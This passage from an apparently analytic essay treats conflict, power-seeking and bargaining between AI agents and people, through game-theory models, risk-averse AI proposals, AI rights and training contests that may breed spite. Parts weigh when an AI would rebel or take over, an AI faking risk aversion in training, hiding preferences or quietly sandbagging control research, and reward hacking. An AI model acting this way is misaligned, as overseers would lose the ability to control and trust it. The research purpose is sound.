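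They then checked whether the arrangements that were good for one agent were also good for the other. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two agents' power rose and fell together perfectly, and a negative correlation that what helped one tended to hurt the other. They repeated the calculation with short-sighted and far-sighted agents, and with a rule that the agents couldn't occupy the same square. All four correlations were negative:

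| | Agents can share a square | Agents can't share a square |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-sighted (discount factor 0.1)** | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| **Far-sighted (discount factor 0.99)** | −0.32 | −0.45 |

In one comparison where the agents could share a square, the human agent's power was 0.680 when the AI agent stood in a corridor and 0.653 when it stood at a junction, where it had more ways to move. When the agents couldn't share a square, the human agent had more power with the AI agent at the junction, because in the corridor the AI agent was next to the human agent and blocked its path. Short-sighted agents both had less power when they were next to each other, so they had a common interest in staying apart, which made their conflict milder.

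Far-sighted agents conflicted more when they couldn't share a square. The AI agent had the most power where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that this advantage appeared fairly suddenly once the discount factor rose above about 0.9. A more patient agent could therefore see a use for blocking its rival that a less patient one would miss.

Earlier experiments in the same series used a grid of nine squares. The correlation was about −0.5 when the agents had unrelated goals and exactly 1 when they had identical goals. It rose to zero only when the goals were identical about 20% of the time and unrelated otherwise. The 20% figure depends on this way of mixing the goals, so it isn't an estimate of how similar real agents' goals need to be.

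The experiments show that agents can come into conflict without having opposed goals, but the design makes conflict likely. Each agent's rewards depend on where both agents stand, so each has preferences about the other's position. A weather forecaster and a star cataloguer might not have such preferences. The human agent is also at a disadvantage from the start because it never adapts to the AI agent. Thorstad's objection to reassigning values at random applies here as well. The experiments predate today's language-model agents. Harris later released software for running more experiments like these, and researchers have recently asked more generally what can be predicted about agents whose goals are unknown.

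### When the pursuit of power is predictable

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power would predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. A simplified version of the argument uses four possible outcomes and gives an agent two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

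| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent that likes three of the four outcomes** | 100% chance of success | 83% chance of success |
| **Agent that likes one of the four outcomes** | 33% chance of success | 50% chance of success |

Tarsney distinguishes "easy to please" agents, which mainly want the power to prevent a few bad outcomes, from "hard to please" agents, which want the power to bring about a few good ones. Someone who doesn't know which kind an agent is can't predict which option it will choose.

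This problem disappears if one option gives an agent absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No rational agent can expect to do better than that, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the usefulness of power to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, even if they are not yet powerful. Even these agents may not pursue it if they already expect to do very well, or if trying would require too great a sacrifice.

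How much A should worry therefore depends on what B could gain from its lead, as well as on the size of the lead. If B's 10 extra units gave it a good chance of controlling everything, A would have reason to worry across a wide range of goals B might have. If they only made B somewhat stronger in a world with many capable rivals, A would need to know more about what B wants to judge whether to worry.

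### Making AI systems risk-averse

Developers could try to give AI systems goals that make an attack unattractive. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends training AI systems to get sharply diminishing returns from resources. If their other goals turn out to be harmful, people could then pay them to cooperate. The recommended utility function is:

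u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the system's wealth in dollars and α measures how averse it is to risk. Unlike a square root, this function never exceeds 1, however large w is. At α = 0.01, a system would take a certain $70 over an even chance of any sum, however large. Its choices between gambles also wouldn't depend on its wealth, so paying it wouldn't make it more willing to take risks.

Suppose such a system thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and a 51% chance of receiving a promised payment if it cooperates. Forethought calculates that a payment of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate, or around 10 cents a day if the system discounts future payments at 10% a year. Even if α were 10,000 times lower, $3.94 million would be enough. A system that assigned the same probabilities but valued every dollar equally would need a promise of about 98% of what it could win by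 rebelling.

The proposal to pay AI systems for cooperating fails if the system thinks a successful rebellion is more likely than payment. If it puts the chance of a successful rebellion at 90% and the chance of payment at 80%, no sum will persuade it to cooperate. The proposal therefore doesn't work on systems powerful enough to be almost certain of success. Payments also don't remove a system's fear of elimination, because a system that expected its developers to delete it before it could spend the money would have little reason to cooperate.

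Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. Suppose the system could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. At α = 0.01, it values cooperation at 0.50 and theft at 0.09, so it cooperates. At α = 0.1, it values cooperation at 0.51 and theft at 0.63, so it steals. Forethought also warns that risk-averse systems might disobey instructions that slightly raise the chance of something they regard as a catastrophe. A system that already has ambitious goals might only pretend to learn risk aversion during training.

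The greatest uncertainty is whether an AI that is cautious about small gambles would also be cautious when it had an opportunity to seize power, a situation developers can't safely stage for a test. In Forethought's initial experiments, the risk aversion that language models learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach risk aversion as a character trait to two Qwen and two Gemma models. They wrote a description of a risk-averse agent and gave it to one copy of each model. They then trained another copy to respond like the first without seeing the description.

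The models were tested on hypothetical choices. In one, a model has $70,000 and can choose between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. If either gamble fails, it loses everything. The target level of risk aversion favours the smaller prize because the chance of ruin is lower.

On questions in this format, the Gemma models learned the trait much better than the Qwen models did. When the researchers changed the format, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, while models trained on examples in the original format did so 46% to 57% of the time. For the Gemma models, training on examples worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

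As a side effect, the training also strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards. Dhoot and colleagues found only modest changes in the models' stated inclination to seek power. The results show that training can change how models answer questions about risk, but because no real money or power was at stake, they don't show how the models would respond to a real chance to seize resources.

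### Satisfying cheap preferences

Another 2026 proposal is to give AI systems what they want when that is easy to do, as long as developers don't catch them undermining human control. For example, a system might want a high reward score in training without caring whether anyone later uses the trained model. Developers could run the training step with a high score and then discard the updated model. The system would get what it wanted without gaining power.

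The reasoning is the same as for B when it needs only 5 units. A system that expects to get what it wants by cooperating puts that at risk if it rebels. If it is 95% sure that developers will keep their promise, it has reason to rebel only if it thinks its chance of success is about 95% or higher. Developers can therefore lose its cooperation either by being untrustworthy or by letting it become too powerful.

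Preferences that are easy to satisfy may also be hard to identify. A system might hide them because it expects developers to disapprove, or because it doesn't believe their offer to satisfy them. In an informal trial, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own. Those denials could be true, or they could reflect what the model thought it was supposed to say.

The proposal can backfire if the system also has ambitious goals. Suppose it mostly wants high scores but also has a weaker wish to control as many resources as possible. Once it can count on the scores, the wish for control may influence its behavior more. The fear of losing the scores would still discourage it from taking risks, but it might quietly do poor work on research meant to keep AI systems under control. A system whose other goals were harmless might instead become more helpful, because it would no longer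 need to cheat to get a high score. It might also put less effort into its work. Developers could test for this on tasks they know how to check.

Some preferences can't be satisfied for everyone by giving out more resources. If two systems each want to hold more resources than the other, at least one will be dissatisfied however much developers give them.

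## Patience, repeated dealing and institutions

In a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, agent A does best by defecting, whatever agent B does. If the two will meet again, A may lose B's future cooperation by defecting. Much of the institutionalists' optimism is based on this possible loss, which political scientists call the shadow of the future. The loss matters more to A the more patient it is, as measured by its discount factor.

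### How patient an agent has to be

Suppose the game has no fixed last round, and each agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Let T be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator (5), R the payoff for mutual cooperation (3), P the payoff for mutual defection (1) and δ the discount factor. If A always cooperates, it gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ). If it defects now, it gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). A therefore cooperates if

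R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 to A and defecting is worth 6.5. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7. Patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because A should still defect if it expects B to defect in every round.

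A terminal concern with the gap raises the threshold. Under Grieco's formula, defecting on a cooperator is worth 5 + 5k, while mutual cooperation and mutual defection keep their values of 3 and 1. The threshold becomes (2 + 5k)/(4 + 5k):

| Sensitivity coefficient k | Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.93 |

The threshold never reaches 1, so a patient enough agent will cooperate at any finite k. An agent that dislikes trailing but doesn't enjoy leading still has a threshold of 0.5, because defecting is worth only 5 to it.

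Unequal deals need more patience even when k is zero. If mutual cooperation brings A 2 units a round and B 4, and the other payoffs stay the same, A's threshold rises to 0.75 and B's falls to 0.25. Fearon likewise finds in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that unequal agreements between equally powerful states are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to break them. With k = 0.5, the same deal is worth 1 to A in each round, no more than mutual defection, so no amount of patience will make A keep to it.

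The threat of future defection also deters an agent only if its partner will still be able to carry it out. If defecting eliminates the partner with probability q, and the survivor then gets 4 units a round, the threshold becomes 2/(4 − 3q), which is 0.8 when q is 0.5. Once q exceeds 2/3, even the most patient agent defects. Fearon makes this point about power-sharing after civil wars, where the faction that gains control of the state may need to cheat only once to weaken its opponents permanently.

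### Patience and the risk of elimination

Patience can make an agent refuse a deal that threatens its survival. Suppose a deal would raise A's income from 1 to 1.1 units per period but would also strengthen B, raising A's risk of elimination from 2% to 5% per period. A receives its income at the start of each period and then survives with probability s. A stream of y units per period is therefore worth y/(1 − δs) to A, where δ is A's discount factor.

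| Discount factor | Value of refusing | Value of accepting | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14.5 | 11.3 | Refuse |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 2.10 | Accept |

The patient agent refuses because it would probably lose many future periods of income in exchange for an extra tenth of a unit per period. The impatient agent gives those periods little weight. A is indifferent at a discount factor of about 0.78. With a discount factor of 0.6, A would be patient enough to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the threshold is 0.5, but impatient enough to accept this deal.

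Patience has the opposite effect when a deal makes A safer. Suppose A could contribute 0.1 units per period to a joint defence that cut its risk of elimination from 5% to 2%. At a discount factor of 0.95, joining is worth 13.0 and staying out is worth 10.3, so A joins. At 0.5, the values are 1.76 and 1.90, so A stays out. Patience helps agents resist the temptation to cheat, but it can prevent cooperation when a partner's gains reduce an agent's chance of survival.

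### Holding out for better terms

A long future also gives agents more reason to haggle. Fearon argues that governments usually have to agree on terms and then enforce them, so they face a coordination game followed by a prisoner's dilemma, rather than just one or the other. His model begins with a war of attrition, in which each side holds out for the deal it prefers until one gives way. The two sides then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the terms they agreed on.

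In one of Fearon's examples, a state gets 1 unit a year from its preferred deal, 0 from the other deal and −5 while there is no agreement. Winning the standoff brings an extra unit a year forever, which is worth 10 units today at a discount rate of 10% a year. A state that waits loses 5 units a year compared with giving way. It is indifferent between the two only if its opponent gives way at a rate of 0.5 a year, since 0.5 × 10 = 5. If both sides give way at that rate, the standoff lasts one year on average and has a 63% chance of ending within the first year.

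If the discount rate falls to 1% a year, winning is worth 100 units and each side concedes at a rate of 0.05 a year. The average delay grows to ten years, and the chance of agreement in the first year drops to about 10%. Patience therefore makes a deal enforceable but also gives each side more reason to hold out for the terms it wants.

This is the slowest outcome the model allows. In other outcomes of the same model, one side gives way at once. In many models where the parties can propose any division and know each other's costs, they agree immediately. Fearon therefore predicts only that long standoffs will sometimes occur between patient states.

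The early Cold War fits this account. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining advantage for little in return. Dulles thought the arms race was costly but worth prolonging for better terms. Border disputes can also last for decades, while governments often agree quickly on joint action in currency markets, where the benefits soon expire. Fearon offers these cases only as rough support, because a government's discount rate is hard to measure and many other things can delay a treaty.

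Two AI agents choosing permanent rules for sharing a data centre would have more reason to hold out for better terms than two agents sharing it for one night. Exchanging offers faster would not necessarily help, because in this model the delay comes from waiting for the other side to give way. The agents could sign a short-term agreement and renegotiate it later, which would lower the stakes but also weaken each agent's reason to comply.

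### Short tasks, long-running goals and replacement

Many AI agents work on tasks that end after a few interactions. If the task has a known last round, an agent can defect in that round without being punished later. Both agents can foresee this, so cooperating in the second-to-last round can't earn any later reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fearon thinks this effect matters little in practice because it can disappear if the players are unsure when the last round will be.

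When the end is uncertain, an agent's effective discount factor is its discount factor multiplied by the chance of another round. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 40% chance of meeting its partner again has an effective discount factor of about 0.40, so it defects. If the chance rises to 60%, the effective discount factor is about 0.59 and cooperation can last. So an agent with a long-running goal may behave like an impatient one if it rarely deals with the same partner twice.

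A replacement date can make an agent more willing to take risks. Suppose A gives equal weight to every period until its owner replaces it, and none to what happens afterwards. It would accept the deal that raises its income to 1.1 and its risk of elimination to 5% only if it had seven or fewer periods left. Its owner might object, since the company will still have to deal with a stronger B after A has gone.

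If A cares about a goal that its successor will also pursue, the prospect of being replaced need not make A care less about future dealings. But B must be able to connect the successor with A's conduct. If the successor starts with a clean record, B can't punish it for what A did. If the company that runs A and its successor is liable for their promises, B can rely on the company's reputation instead.

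Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that AI systems often lack the conditions that sustain cooperation in repeated games. Their partners may be anonymous or work through intermediaries, and a developer can retrain a system or deploy it through a shell that hides who is responsible. When language-model agents do learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the experiment usually gives them identifiable partners and stable rules, which the thresholds derived above also assume.

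### What institutions can do

In *The demand for international regimes*, Keohane (1982) asks why governments create institutions instead of negotiating each deal separately. He defines a regime as the principles, norms, rules and procedures that govern an area such as trade. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that independent parties could reach an efficient outcome by bargaining if the law settled who was liable for what, information was perfect and making deals cost nothing. World politics meets none of these conditions, so a regime can help by improving any of them.

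Regimes do least to establish liability. Keohane compares them to contracts that the parties keep renegotiating, and notes that any punishment has to come from the member states. Regimes are better at supplying information and making deals easier to reach, especially where many issues are linked. Suppose two AI research agents need 20 hours to negotiate each data swap from scratch. If they first spend 50 hours agreeing on standing rules, each swap takes only 5 hours, so the rules save time overall from the fourth swap onwards.

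Negotiating many issues together also makes it easier to arrange side payments. Keohane adds that members may follow a norm of helping one another without calculating the return each time, so a member can accept a single agreement that leaves it worse off. A relative-gains concern weakens this norm, because an agent that fears its partner's growth can't assume that favours will even out before the partner uses its lead.

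Keohane and Martin argue that institutions can ease fears of unequal gains as well as cheating. Institutions can reveal who is gaining what, for example by disclosing the military spending of allies. They can also make one of several agreements stand out and help keep gains even over time. But information won't reassure A if it confirms that B would profit from an attack, so an institution may also have to change what B gains or what B can do with it.

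**Monitoring.** Slow detection makes cheating more profitable. If B needs n rounds to discover that A is defecting, A gets 5 units per round until then and 1 per round afterwards. Cooperation then requires δⁿ to be at least 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.5 if B finds out after one round, 0.87 after five and 0.93 after ten. Fearon points out that the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere was easy to enforce because each side could detect the other's tests and resume its own. Satellites later made it possible to negotiate limits on missiles.

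At a discount factor of 0.95, A refused an increase in income from 1 to 1.1 because its risk of elimination would rise to 5%. A would accept if the owner of the data centre could keep that risk below about 2.7% by stopping B from using its gains for attacks. As with the data swap, the owner would have to monitor all of B's computing, not only the hours it gains.

**Staged exchange.** Suppose A and B hold 10 units each, and a fight would destroy 10% of everything. One available deal gives A 4 units and B 10, and a second gives A 10 and B 4. If they complete either deal first, the one that gains more has reason to attack before the other deal begins. They can instead split each deal into ten instalments and alternate between them. After the first instalment, A has 10.4 units and B has 11. B could expect only about 10.4 from attacking, so it waits. The next instalment brings both to 11.4, and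 they can continue until each has 24. Staging also limits what either side can steal by failing to deliver. It can't equalise the gains if there is no second deal that favours A.

Enforceable contracts reduce the patience A needs from B, because a court can penalise B for breaking a promise. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a penalty of more than 2 units for defecting on a cooperator makes cooperation B's best reply even in a single round. With k = 1, the penalty has to exceed 7 because B also values its lead over A, assuming the penalty doesn't count towards the gap. If B pays the penalty to A as compensation, each unit also narrows the gap by 2, so anything above 7/3 units is enough.

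Institutions that help their members can harm outsiders. Keohane notes that members design some of them, such as alliances and cartels, to do this. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which pricing agents based on language models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Their customers would have been better off if the agents had been less able to cooperate.

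### Can AI agents verify and commit better than states?

A government can't show a rival its future decisions, but an AI agent might let another agent inspect the program that will make its decisions. Each could then run a program that cooperates only if the other is running the same program. If both do this in a single prisoner's dilemma, each gets 3. An agent that switched to a defecting program would get only 1, because its partner would detect the switch and defect too. Cooperation then requires no patience, and it works at any k because the two agents get equal payoffs in both outcomes.

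The check doesn't have to be perfect. If it misses a defecting program with probability e, that program earns 1 + 4e on average, so defecting is no better than cooperating as long as e is at most 50%. With k = 1, the limit falls to about 22%.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) extends this idea to agents that choose their programs at different times. Before bargaining, each agent can commit to constraints, such as never accepting less than half of a resource. It can also delay, improve its ability to commit, or open and close channels that reveal the other's commitments. An agent might close a channel to show its rival that an early, aggressive demand can't influence it. But the rival can do the same, so agents that can verify each other may choose not to.

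The ability to commit can also make conflict worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, describes two agents that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If commitments take time to verify, both agents may commit before either learns of the other's demand. A reader of *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggested a milder kind of commitment, in which two agents that each insist on 51% destroy part of each other's share and end up with 47% each.

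The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends research on safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, two agents could agree to simulate a war if bargaining failed and to honour the result without fighting. This would reduce waste, but it would not remove A's reason to fear a lopsided deal. After the deal of 4 and 10, a simulated war would leave A with 8.7 units on average, compared with 7.8 after a real one, so A would still do better to refuse the deal and keep its original 10.

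Agents might also make higher demands if they expected failure to be less harmful. The center therefore studies rules under which an agent's demands stay the same whether or not its partner joins the arrangement. Its researchers have found conditions under which each agent would choose to take part, but these results depend on assumptions about what the agents believe and can verify. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* also makes strong assumptions, namely that every commitment is fully credible, that the agents have no private information, and that only two interact at a time.

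To make the deal of 4 and 10 safe, B would have to prove that it will never attack A. Showing A one peaceful program would not be enough, because B might run another copy elsewhere, pay a third agent to attack, or have an owner who retrains it. Satellites can't find hidden copies of an AI system the way they can count missile silos. So although AI agents may be better than states at proving what a particular program will do, they may be worse at proving that no other program exists.

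Inspection can also create the danger it is meant to prevent. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was convinced that American inspectors would spy, and compared them to a mouse in a room with cheese. An agent that examines its rival's code may likewise find a way to break in. A third party could examine both agents and report only whether they comply, but both would have to trust it to keep their secrets. Binding commitments would be easier to arrange for resources that neither agent controls, such as computing time that a data centre's owner releases only when both agents have done what they promised.

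### Contract and property rights for AI systems

A legal system could provide some of this enforcement. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems with roughly human-level abilities the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for certain harms. In the paper's model, people and such systems are in a prisoner's dilemma if their goals conflict. For example, a company has reason to shut down a system whose goals overlap its own by 40% if it can build one with an 80% overlap. The system has reason to resist, so each side does best by trying to disable the other first.

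Salib and Goldstein consider other legal changes less promising. Punishing a system for misbehaviour has little effect if it already expects to be shut down. A right not to be shut down would be hard to promise credibly as the system grew stronger, and would benefit the system mainly by making people worse off. A peace treaty would also fail, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, nobody would be left to sue.

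But courts can enforce small contracts. People might give an AI system computing time for its own goals in return for a cure for a disease. Each exchange benefits both sides, and an attack would end all future exchanges. The Institute for Law & AI's summary of the proposal notes that corporations and nation-states already have the same rights.

How well repeated dealing deters an attack depends on patience. If B's discount factor is 0.95, continued trade worth just over 0.14 units per period would outweigh the 2.8 units B could gain by attacking A after the deal of 4 and 10. If the discount factor is 0.5, the trade would have to be worth more than 1.4 units per period. Even a patient B might trade only until it was strong enough to gain more by attacking.

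Trade can also leave both sides with reason to fear each other. Suppose future business raises the value of mutual peace from 3 to 6, while the other payoffs stay at 5, 1 and 0. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers peace if it expects the other to keep the peace, but should still attack first if it thinks the other is more likely than not to attack. If both have a k above 0.2, the value they place on coming out ahead makes attacking a peaceful opponent worth more than 6, which restores the prisoner's dilemma.

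A further objection is that people may eventually have little to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that people could remain useful trading partners even if AI systems were better at every task, because the systems may gain more by concentrating on what they do best and trading for the rest. Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect some gains from trade, but those gains may be smaller than what a system could get by seizing the land and energy that people use.

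The proposal also depends on courts that can enforce judgments against AI systems, and on knowing who owes what after a system has been copied or retrained. Salib and Goldstein limit it to moderately powerful systems, since one that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and have no reason to fear a court. They accept that these rights would not prevent every conflict, and consider imposing legal duties on AI systems as well. Such duties would be easier to enforce against a system that owns property, because it could lose that property. But a system could also use its property to fund an attack, so a court that protects its earnings would need some way to see how it spends them.

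## Training that rewards beating others

Monitoring, staged exchange and courts can make a partner safer to deal with, but they don't remove an agent's terminal concern with the gap between its own gains and its partner's. Developers have little reason to give an agent this concern deliberately, but they might produce it by training AI systems in contests and keeping the winners.

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, studies spite, a more extreme disposition than wanting to be ahead. A spiteful agent might want to harm everyone, only those that have wronged it, or only members of a particular group. An agent that wants to be ahead can get there by improving its own score, which would not satisfy a spiteful agent. But a contest can reward both dispositions, because lowering a rival's score is one way to win.

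### Four routes to spite

Spite can raise an agent's payoff because others give way to it, and a strong dislike of trailing has the same effect. In the game of chicken, suppose again that a driver who swerves alone gets 1 while the other gets 4, and that a crash gives each −10. A driver with a sensitivity coefficient of k = 4 values swerving alone at 1 − 4 × 3 = −11, so it would rather crash. A rival that knows this and cares only about its own payoff will swerve, which gives the driver 4. The driver's preference is real rather than a bluff or a tactic, and a training process that rewards high payoffs would reinforce it. Economists study this possibility in indirect evolutionary game theory, where agents pursue whatever preferences they have and selection acts on the resulting payoffs.

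The advantage shrinks as such drivers become common, because two of them will crash when they meet. If ordinary drivers take turns swerving, and so average 2.5 with one another, drivers with k = 4 outscore them only while they make up less than 12% of the population. The advantage also depends on rivals knowing what these drivers are like. Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a concern with others' payoffs does not spread if nobody can observe it.

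A second route doesn't depend on how other agents react. If developers keep only the agent with the highest score, an agent improves its chances of being kept by harming the others, even if they never learn who did it. A wish to harm rivals then leads directly to behaviour that helps the agent get kept.

AI systems could also learn spite from people. In economic games, people take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again, and negotiators often overestimate how far their interests conflict. A system trained on such examples might imitate the behaviour or infer that people value revenge for its own sake.

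Finally, a system might learn something useful and apply it too widely. Suppose two agents cooperate in training because each would punish a defection forever. Neither defects, so neither carries out the punishment, and training never corrects it if it is too harsh. The agents might end up wanting to harm offenders far more than deterrence requires. Macé and colleagues add that this desire may be easier to learn than a rule for choosing punishments by their consequences.

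Experiments on other kinds of bad training give mixed support to this last route. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that language models became broadly misaligned after reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. The models also cheated on new kinds of tasks, but did not become egregiously misaligned. Both experiments rewarded wrong or dishonest work rather than victory over a rival, so they are only indirect evidence about spite.

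### When harm improves an agent's standing

Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to destroy 3 of one rival's points. If developers select agents by their own scores, doing this always counts against the agent. Suppose developers instead select by each agent's score minus the average score of the others. In a group of n agents, the attack lowers the others' average by 3/(n − 1), so the attacker's relative score changes by 3/(n − 1) − 1.

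| Number of agents | Change in the others' average | Change in the attacker's standing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | +2 |
| 3 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 10 | −0.33 | −0.67 |

The attack raises the attacker's standing if the victim's loss is more than n − 1 times the attacker's own loss. In larger groups, most of the benefit goes to bystanders. With ten agents, each of the eight bystanders gains 0.44 in standing, while the attacker's standing falls by 0.67. If three agents each attack the next in a circle, each loses 4 points and nobody's standing changes.

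Harming rivals can raise an agent's standing even in a large group. If an agent could give up 1 point to corrupt data that all its rivals use, and each rival lost 3 points as a result, its standing against their average would rise by 2 in a group of any size. Whether training rewards harm also depends on how the developer selects agents. Suppose A has 10 points, B has 11 and ninety-eight other agents have 5 each. If A gives up 1 point to make B lose 3, A's standing against the average of the others falls by 0.97, but A moves into first place with 9 points to B's 8. A developer who keeps only the top scorer would therefore reward the attack.

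Biologists have a matching result for small populations. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, a trait spreads if r × b is greater than c, where c is what the acting individual loses, b is what the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, measured against the population as a whole. An individual's average relatedness to the whole population, itself included, is then zero. Its relatedness to itself is 1, so its average relatedness to the others must be −1/(n − 1). A harm of 3 is a gain of −3, so r × b is 3/(n − 1). The attack spreads if this is greater than the attacker's loss of 1, which is the same condition as in the table.

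The effect of rewarding agents for beating others depends on how many rivals each agent competes against, which may be far fewer than the whole population. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) discusses a 2003 model by Morgan and Steiglitz. In the standard model of evolution, a strategy spreads if it earns more than the population average. Attackers always earn 1 point less than peaceful agents, so they die out. In Morgan and Steiglitz's model, a strategy instead spreads if it earns more than the opponents it meets. An attacker finishes 2 points ahead of each peaceful opponent, so attackers take over, even in a population of a million. A developer who runs a million two-player matches and keeps the winner of each is therefore comparing agents in groups of two.

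*Prejudice driven spite* (2025) also finds that, under strong selection, spite becomes rarer as populations grow. The model uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The paper proposes a different explanation, which is that spiteful populations are only weakly stable and mutants can displace large ones more easily than small ones.

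### Which contests give an agent the opportunity

Comparing agents rewards them for harming a competitor only if they can affect that competitor's score. Many ways of training and testing AI systems compare them without allowing this. For example, when a leaderboard ranks models that took the same test separately, a model can rise only by improving its own answers, unless it can tamper with a rival or the scoring.

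Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares a model's answers with one another. As *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes, the model answers the same prompt several times. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. If two of four answers earn 1 and two earn 0, each successful answer scores +1. If only one succeeds, it scores about +1.73.

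An answer therefore gets more credit when the others fail. But the model writes each answer separately and one can't interfere with the others, so the method doesn't reward sabotage. It would if the attempts ran on a shared machine where one could delete another's files.

Competition can still encourage a model to harm someone other than its competitor. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. They then trained the model on the message most readers preferred. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though they had instructed the models to stay truthful. For example, disinformation in one model's social media posts rose from 1.7% to as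 much as 4.8%. The exception was disinformation in the other model's posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

These harms affected the readers. The same model wrote both the winning and the losing message, so it gained nothing by making the losing one worse. The experiment shows that a contest can reward dishonesty, but it gives no evidence that the model wanted to hurt competitors.

In zero-sum self-play, a system plays copies of itself, and every move that helps one copy hurts the other. Tournaments vary more in what they reward. A knockout tournament rewards a player for finishing ahead of each opponent, while Axelrod's tournaments rewarded a high total score across many partners.

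### Why selfishness is not spite

Hendrycks argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems, meaning those that behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend this. Companies and armed forces will adopt the agents that perform best, even if they are less safe, and will copy the successful designs. An agent that avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will tend to do better. Software can change and multiply quickly, so many generations could pass in a short time.

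*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly treats the choices of developers and users as a form of selection that continues after training. It warns that selecting systems on their performance relative to other agents could favour spite and vengefulness as well as selfishness. But these traits need separate arguments. *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation* (2013) distinguishes selfish individuals, which gain by harming their neighbours, from spiteful ones, which reduce their own fitness to harm them. In Hendrycks's example of selfishness, a male lion gains offspring by killing another male's cubs, because their mother is then ready to mate sooner. An agent that takes 3 points from a rival for itself is also selfish, whereas one that gives up 1 point to destroy 3 of a rival's is spiteful.

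A purely selfish agent has k = 0, so it minds a rival's gains only if they threaten its own payoff. If Hendrycks is right, A has more reason to fear what B will do with its gains, but it doesn't follow that A cares about the gap for its own sake. A selfish agent can even ruin a competitor just to take its customers. In a market of two it gets all of them, but in a market of a hundred it has to share them with ninety-eight others.

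Selfishness of this kind appears when models learn from their own payoffs. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from several families on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models cooperated somewhat at first but drifted towards constant defection. In another game, two agents divided ten coins, each worth 10 points to one agent and 1 to the other. The agents truthfully shared the information that showed who valued the coins more, but then each claimed all ten.

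If both agents claim everything, they get five coins each. The agent that values the coins less gains 5 points, and its partner loses 50. The pair's total falls, but the agent does gain, so spite isn't needed to explain its behaviour. The training method compared each agent's payoff with its own payoffs in other plays of the game, so it did not reward finishing ahead of the opponent.

### Winning contests without valuing victory

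Even if training selects an agent for winning, the agent may not come to value winning. In a two-player zero-sum game, the rival's payoff W equals −V, where V is the agent's own. Grieco's formula then gives

U = V − k(−V − V) = (1 + 2k)V

The agent ranks every outcome in the same order whatever its k, as long as k isn't negative. A game such as noughts and crosses therefore can't show whether an agent only wants a good result for itself or also wants its opponent to lose. Zero-sum training on its own doesn't favour either goal. Which goal the agent learns depends on other influences, such as which is easier to learn or which the model has already picked up from human text.

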